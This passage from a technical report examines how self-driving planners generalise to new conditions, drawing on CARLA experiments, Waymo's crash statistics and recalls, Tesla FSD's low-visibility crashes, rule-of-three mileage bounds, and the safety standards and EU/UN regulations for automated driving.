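Training the same design again can produce a planner that drives differently, which the tables above don't account for. Codevilla, López and colleagues already showed this in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They trained planners by imitation in one CARLA town and tested them in another town with new weather, comparing their own design, CILRS, with four others on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic.

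CILRS completed 97% of its drives on empty streets in the training town and 90% in the new town and weather. In regular traffic its success rate fell from 83% to 56%, and in dense traffic from 42% to 24%. The Kendall correlation between the five planners' rankings in the two settings, again calculated from the published table, is 1.0 on empty streets, 0.4 in regular traffic and 0.1 in dense traffic. Some differences between planners are within the test's noise, but training-town scores clearly predicted the new-town ranking least well in dense traffic.

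Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times on the same data to measure the effect of the random seed. They report that its success rate could vary by up to 42% in dense traffic. Pretraining the image network on ImageNet reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

Two copies of the planner that differed only in their random seed failed in different ways in dense traffic in the new town and weather. One used the throttle more and often hit other vehicles. The other completed more drives but tended to stop for no good reason and run out of time. This is underspecification in a driving policy, since the same training data and settings produced both planners.

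These experiments used small networks by today's standards, and more training can reduce the variation between runs. Roach, an older planner trained by reinforcement learning, averaged a driving score of 22 on Longest6 v2 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 14. Jaeger and colleagues' final CaRL model, trained on 30 times as much data, averaged 64 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2. Both planners were tested in towns where training was allowed, so these results do not show how much the random seed matters in a new town.

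Gerstenecker and colleagues tested most planners with the weights their developers released. They repeated each test with three seeds, but this captures only variation in the simulator. Some of the changes in rank in *Fail2Drive* might therefore disappear or reverse if the developers retrained their planners.

### From simulators to real roads

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulated test can mislead. If the simulator is easier than reality, the test misses failures and creates false confidence. If the simulator contains difficulties that do not exist in reality, the test produces false alarms.

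*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports what looks like a false alarm in simulator testing. The researchers ran the same driving system on a real road, in a standard simulator, and in a simulator with more realistic images reconstructed from camera recordings. The system failed every run in the standard simulator but completed every run with the realistic images, where its path was also closer to the one it took on the real road. The results are preliminary and cover a single scenario, but they suggest that a camera-based planner can fail in a simulator because of how the simulator renders images.

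In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness in reality, though they do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. But a planner trained on real images might do badly in CARLA only because the images look artificial, and still drive well on a real road. The argument is more convincing for planners trained in CARLA, since they drive into walls even though they were trained on the simulator's graphics.

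Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 132 directly compared simulated results with real ones. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of evidence: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator may produce convincing camera images without reproducing the collisions that would occur in real driving, so agreement on one kind of evidence does not establish agreement on the others.

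*Sim2Val* (2025) reports more encouraging evidence. It took events such as intersections and stops from road tests of an end-to-end policy and recreated them in simulation. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording, then let the policy drive for eight. Measures such as the distance to the nearest road user correlated highly with the same measures from the real drive.

That correlation compares different events for the same policy. It does not show that a simulator ranks different policies correctly, or that a policy that loses 20 points in a simulated new city would lose a similar amount in the real one. Testing this would require running several policies in the same new city, both in simulation and on the road.

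## The record of deployed vehicles

Most public evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They have also failed repeatedly in a few situations, such as near stopped school buses and in freeway construction zones. A low average crash rate can hide such failures because these situations make up a tiny share of driving.

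### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five US metropolitan areas. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
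| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates correspond to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Because there were so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could be from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exact.

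Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The human benchmarks come from police records and estimates of total mileage for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is importance weighting with locations as the inputs. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected for unreported crashes, so they probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

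The human benchmark excludes freeways. It may also include crashes during storms when Waymo had suspended service. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Outside analysts have mostly agreed with Waymo about its safety. Analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support its claim to be safer than human drivers, according to *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), an NPR report on KIOS. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The newspaper used federal data supplied by Waymo, so its analysis is a better check on the company's calculations than on the accuracy of its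 records.

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities. It ranges from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. In *Shift & Drift*, every planner did far worse in new cities, but the comparison favors Waymo because it chose its cities and could map them and adjust its software before it opened to the public. The planners in the simulator had no such preparation.

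The crash rates measure performance in deployment directly, but they do not show how well any earlier test predicted it. Checking that would require each software version's test score before release and its crash rate afterwards. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and one update can change how the cars behave.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop and wait when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

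Waymo's December 2025 recall of 3,067 cars was a software update. The company explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After a car had stopped for a school bus, the new software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and made it drive on to clear the path.

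The cars had therefore detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. The failure began with a change in the software rather than the roads, so a developer who looked only for unfamiliar streets or weather would have missed it.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. KIOS reported that the Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations by then, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo installed its fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025.

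The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, in clear, dry weather in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

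In this case the software stopped and requested human help, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. Filos and colleagues' planner does something similar when its models disagree. Both designs depend on the human giving the right answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

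The fix may still have reduced the number of violations per mile, because Waymo's cars drove much further after it than before. The fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and about 4 million in spring 2026. As a rough estimate, it covered three times as many miles between the fix and the end of March as between the faulty release and the fix. If the fix had halved the rate of violations, about 60% of them would still have come after it. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rate because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Even a halved rate would fall well short of Waymo's aim, which was to stop the violations.

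### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Here too, the car made the wrong decision about a hazard it had detected. The flood swept the car away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

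The May recall covered 3,791 cars. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain by stopping service at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This protects passengers, but it also makes the crash statistics harder to interpret, because removing a dangerous condition can lower the crash rate without any improvement in how the cars drive.

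In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began operating on freeways in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction.

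NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives different causes for the two groups. The cars in Phoenix did not recognize the signs. In the Bay Area, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. So in at least some of these cases, unlike those with school buses and floodwater, the software did not recognize the hazard. Planners in *Fail2Drive* also drove badly at construction sites, but the researchers had removed the usual sign or cones.

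Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. All the cars run similar software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. The 13 events are therefore weaker evidence of how often such failures occur than 13 unrelated events would be. A single unusual closure can also endanger many people at once.

Such failures have little effect on the overall injury rate. If the comparison with human drivers had included freeways, and all 13 entries had caused an injury crash, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have been 81% instead of 82%. A developer who tracked only that rate would hardly have noticed the problem. If all 13 had caused a serious injury, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have been 72% instead of 95%.

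Waymo suspended freeway service, recalled 3,871 cars and began updating their software on June 16. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service resumed on June 25.

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

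California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. CBS News reported that the department noted the new incidents came after corrective action for earlier incidents in May.

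Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in other states as well. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 cars. The company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and is still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

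The new incidents are not enough to determine whether the June update failed in the situations it was designed for or the cars encountered different ones. Like the original software, a fix may also fail to generalize. If developers test it on recordings of the incidents that prompted it, they are testing in-distribution again, and the next closure may have its cones and signs arranged differently.

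### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a May 8 collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the company's filing, as reported by AutoSpies in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

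The car interpreted the signal correctly but stopped following the instruction while it still applied. A test that scores perception one image at a time could not detect this mistake, because no officer was visible in the images just before the crash and a model that reported no officer would have been correct. The right action depended on earlier images.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

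Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, requires a human driver to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras, so it includes a detector meant to identify when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver to take over.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after a Model Y using it struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on CarComplaints.com. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. This is its highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes, including the fatal one, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD's visibility detector did not detect the poor conditions,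 or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. In some, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This is the clearest example of covariate shift in these records, because fog changes the camera image but not the correct response to a stopped vehicle. The poor-visibility detector, which was meant to be a safeguard, failed along with the driving system. Such a detector does much the same job as OOD detection, and it is reliable only if it works in the conditions that make the driving system fail. Tesla updated the detector after the fatal crash, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine cases.

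The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. We also don't know how many miles the cars drove in fog or glare, so we can't calculate a crash rate for these conditions or compare the system with human drivers, who also see badly in fog.

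### Missing training data as an explanation

Gaps in the training data may not explain all these failures. Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and construction zones do not mention training data. The most likely case of such a gap is the failure to recognize closure signs in Phoenix, but an outdated map or an obstructed view could have had the same result. Waymo attributes the school bus failures to a conflict between a new prediction method and a rule about priority vehicles.

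Developers could settle the question by training two versions of the software that differ only in how many construction zones their training data contains, then comparing them on closures that neither has seen. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with two rare manoeuvres. Records from the road cannot replace such a comparison because the software, the fleet and the streets all change at the same time.

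Even a single crash can be hard to judge without a comparison. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, according to the company's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be true, but the comparison is with a hypothetical driver. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating.

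Records of failures without a crash are even less complete. If a car passes a school bus without hitting anything, the incident doesn't appear in injury statistics, however dangerous the manoeuvre was, and is recorded only if someone witnesses or films it. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without such cameras might have documented no violations. The concentration of reports in Austin and Atlanta may therefore partly reflect closer observation there.

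### Crash risk by condition

Researchers have also used crash records to look for conditions in which automated vehicles do unusually badly. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated-driving or driver-assistance systems with more than 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles had a lower chance of crashing in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as those of human drivers at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times as high in turns.

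A model trained mostly on daytime images might well do worse at dusk, but differences in driving patterns could produce a similar ratio, because a comparison of crashes does not account for miles driven without one. If automated cars do 20% of their driving at dawn or dusk and human drivers do 5%, and each group has the same crash rate per mile then as at other times, the odds that a given crash happened at dawn or dusk are $0.20/0.80=0.25$ for automated cars and $0.05/0.95\approx0.053$ for human drivers. The ratio is 4.75, even though the light did not affect either group's crash risk. Matching each automated crash with similar human crashes removes some differences between the groups, but it cannot supply the missing mileage data.

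Waymo's more recent figures do include mileage, and they do not suggest a general weakness at intersections, where most turns take place. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the human benchmark. The smallest reduction for any type of injury crash was 48%, for front-to-rear collisions (88 crashes against an expected 169).

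These figures do not directly contradict the earlier study, which combined vehicles that ran older software and came from several companies, some with a human driver in charge. Intersection crashes also include many in which the automated car was going straight. Waymo's comparisons by city and by type of crash cannot confirm or refute the earlier result for dawn and dusk. Testing that result would require crash counts and mileage in each kind of light, for automated cars and human drivers on the same roads.

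## What test mileage can establish and what safety standards require

The most direct evidence that a driverless car is safe is the distance it has driven without a crash. This record works like a held-out test in which each mile is one example, so the miles must be drawn independently from the conditions of deployment, and the software must stay the same throughout. Expanding to a new city violates the first condition, and updating the software violates the second.

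### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability $F$ of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on $F$, we look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-F)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation $\ln(1-F)\approx-F$ is accurate for small $F$, and the resulting bound is called the *rule of three*. For 10,000 test examples without an error, it gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much higher bound of 1.2% because it doesn't take into account that there were no errors.

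*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applies the same formula to cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. The table gives this result and three related ones, with the time 100 cars would need if they drove day and night at an average of 25 mph.

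| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, after none in testing | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, after none in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, after one death in testing | 435 million | 20 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

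Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, their death rate could still have been as high as 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

Fleets have since grown so much that Waymo's, at its spring 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, would cover 275 million miles in 16 months. But it would drive those miles with the public on board, after the decision to release. The mileage required also depends on which vehicles the benchmark includes. The figure of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so a benchmark for cars alone would be lower and would take more miles to meet.

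### Rare conditions

A record with no deaths gives a much looser bound on the death rate in rare conditions than on the overall rate. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 1.5 per 100 million miles. If 1 mile in 10,000 was icy, the fleet drove only 20,000 icy miles, and the upper bound for ice is $3/20{,}000$, or about one death in 6,700 miles.

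In the original city, ice is so rare that even this rate would add only 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. In a colder city where 1 mile in 100 is icy, the same rate on ice would cause 150. The car has not changed, but the bound is 100 times higher because icy miles are 100 times as common in the colder city (a density ratio of 100). If the original record had contained no ice, it would provide no bound on deaths on ice beyond the maximum of one per icy mile.

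The 20,000 miles are also less informative than they look if most come from a single ice storm, because they then contain few distinct situations. Showing that the death rate on ice is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million icy miles. If 1 mile in 10,000 is icy, that requires 2.75 trillion miles in total, nearly as many as all Americans drive in a year.

Such a strict standard may be needed even for very rare conditions, where a high failure rate causes few deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the safety standard UL 4600, argues in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that safety depends on more than net failure rates, and that concentrated risk and negligent driving also affect whether people accept the technology. A fleet that saved lives overall but often hit people near school buses would be hard to defend.

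Staged tests provide evidence on rare conditions with less driving. If a car handles 300 staged encounters with a hazard without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1% per encounter. If the same hazard occurred once every 10,000 miles on the road, the car would have to drive about 3 million miles to meet it 300 times. However, the 1% bound applies to the staged version of the hazard, and real ones may differ.

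### New cities and new software

The failure rate $F$ applies only to one software version in one mix of conditions. Strictly, a new release or a new city resets the mile count to zero. For example, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks collects 16 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on each version's death rate is 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the rate for human drivers.

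Starting again from zero would ignore everything that the versions and cities have in common. Developers can carry evidence over if they state what they assume. Suppose the new version fails at most $c$ times as often as the old one in any given condition, and no condition is more than $w$ times as common in the new city. Then

$$F_{\text{new}}\le c\,w\,\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 200 million clean miles, $c=1.5$ and $w=2$, the bound is 4.5 deaths per 100 million miles. This is much better than starting from zero, but it depends on the two assumptions. If the developers are 90% sure of them, their confidence in the bound could drop from 95% to as low as 85%.

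Weather and traffic records can help estimate $w$. $c$ is harder to defend because it has to hold in rare conditions, for which old recordings provide few tests. Waymo's August 2025 release, which made its cars drive past stopped school buses, would have violated any modest value of $c$ in that situation.

### Standards for design and testing

Test mileage can't show before release whether a system is safe, so safety standards require other evidence and an argument that connects it. Usually, the manufacturer first declares an operational design domain (ODD), then has to show that the system is safe throughout it, including in parts that ordinary test drives seldom reach.

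ISO 26262, the established standard for electronics in cars, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's design is inadequate for the situation or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. Most failures under distribution shift also occur without a malfunction.

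ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers improve the design and test it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to handle because nobody can write a test for them directly. Developers have to search for them, for instance by varying simulated scenes, driving in many different places and studying incidents, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A held-out test can't replace this search, because its examples come from the same recordings as the training data.

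A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing roughly estimates the probability that the next scene will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of scenes recorded. If a million recorded scenes include 200 types that occur once, the next scene has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a new type. The estimate depends on how finely the developers classify scenes and applies only to the same mix of roads. It does not identify which new types are dangerous.

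UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. One claim might be that the car never enters a closed lane. The evidence could include track tests and simulations of many closures, and an independent assessor would look for untested situations, such as closures with missing cones. One of the strongest planners in *Fail2Drive* failed when cones were missing. The standard also asks developers to define measurements that would show after release if a claim was false. It does not set a required crash rate, so a safety case depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessor checks it.

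ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, requires developers to specify what their training and test data must cover, investigate the causes of a model's errors, test its robustness, and monitor it in use. These requirements are directly relevant to problems such as the overlap between training and test streets in nuScenes.

### EU and UN rules in late 2026

Under the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD). The car must recognize the limits of that domain, such as fog, snow or darkness, and stop safely when it reaches them. Assessors must be competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448.

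The manufacturer has to show that the system does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement matters under distribution shift because a system with low average risk can still fail in particular conditions, as model A does on rainy nights. The regulation's suggested target for overall risk is $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets this target from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

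The regulation therefore combines documents, audits and tests. Several of its provisions go beyond held-out performance:

- If a condition can occur within the ODD but was not part of the tests, the manufacturer must still show that the car handles it safely.
- The range of critical scenarios should not stop at values already found in databases.
- The approval authority chooses combinations of test conditions, such as speeds and the positions of obstacles, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test.
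- Manufacturers may use simulation only if they show how well its results match physical tests, and it cannot be the sole basis for approval.

The required tests include roadworks, pedestrians crossing the road and hand signals from officers. These tests can expose a failure but can't show that failures are rare. Even after 20 clean runs of one scenario, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

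Approvals under these rules have mostly been for small fleets, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated valet parking, where cars drive at up to 30 km/h.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The rules take two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, such as the United States and China, can choose to write into their own law.

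Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on July 30, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The draft UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to present a safety case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Manufacturers must support the case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and regulators check whether the scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". The law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reports that the draft template contains no numerical performance requirements.

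The lack of a pass mark makes sense because no single test would suit both a valet-parking system and a robotaxi. Without one, however, two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specific to automated driving is in force. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of regulatory documents.

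None of these standards and regulations limits a model's norm, margin or sharpness, or allows such a measure to replace tests. A safety case can include any evidence the manufacturer can defend, so a manufacturer could in principle cite sharpness. The manufacturer would then have to show that flatter models fail less often under the shifts that matter within the ODD, and the experiments on image classifiers do not establish that for driving.

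Regulators are still deciding how to treat end-to-end models, whose decisions are hard to inspect. At an October 2026 meeting indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed determining whether such models need their own requirements. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training and model updates, so that each AI product would not need special tests. Neither proposal relies on complexity measures, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summaries.

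### Conditions that nobody listed

Critics of this approach object that a declared ODD lists only conditions someone foresaw. An entry such as "city streets, day and night, dry or wet" includes an intersection where passing traffic hides a police officer, but does not prompt anyone to test that situation. The requirement to cover foreseeable scenarios helps only if developers or the regulator think of the right ones.

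An ODD can also omit differences that matter between cities. In a proposed correction to the UN guidance on safety cases, WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes that the ODD does not include a definition of traffic behaviour. Two cities could therefore have identical entries for roads, weather and speed limits even if drivers routinely yield to pedestrians in only one of them. A planner trained in that city could mispredict traffic in the other while staying within its ODD.

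Regulators have responded by requiring manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after approval. The UN rules require them to monitor their vehicles and report serious occurrences, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a regulatory feedback loop. The EU rules require them to have processes for finding safety gaps after release and updating the cars.

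The rule of three can also be used to estimate how long monitoring takes to detect a problem. If a problem occurs at rate $F$ per mile, a fleet has a 95% chance of encountering it within $3/F$ miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will probably encounter a once-in-a-million-miles problem within six days. A problem that occurs once in 100 million miles may take 75 weeks to appear, and the software will probably have changed by then. A small fleet in a new city would take far longer, and whatever the fleet's size, the first evidence of a problem may be an injury.

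Near misses could provide an earlier warning, because they are more common than crashes. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested possible warning signs on SHRP2, a collection of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. These results do not show that a fleet with fewer near misses will have fewer crashes later, or that the same signs work for automated cars. Both measures could also miss a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus on an empty road, because it may keep a safe distance from everything around it.
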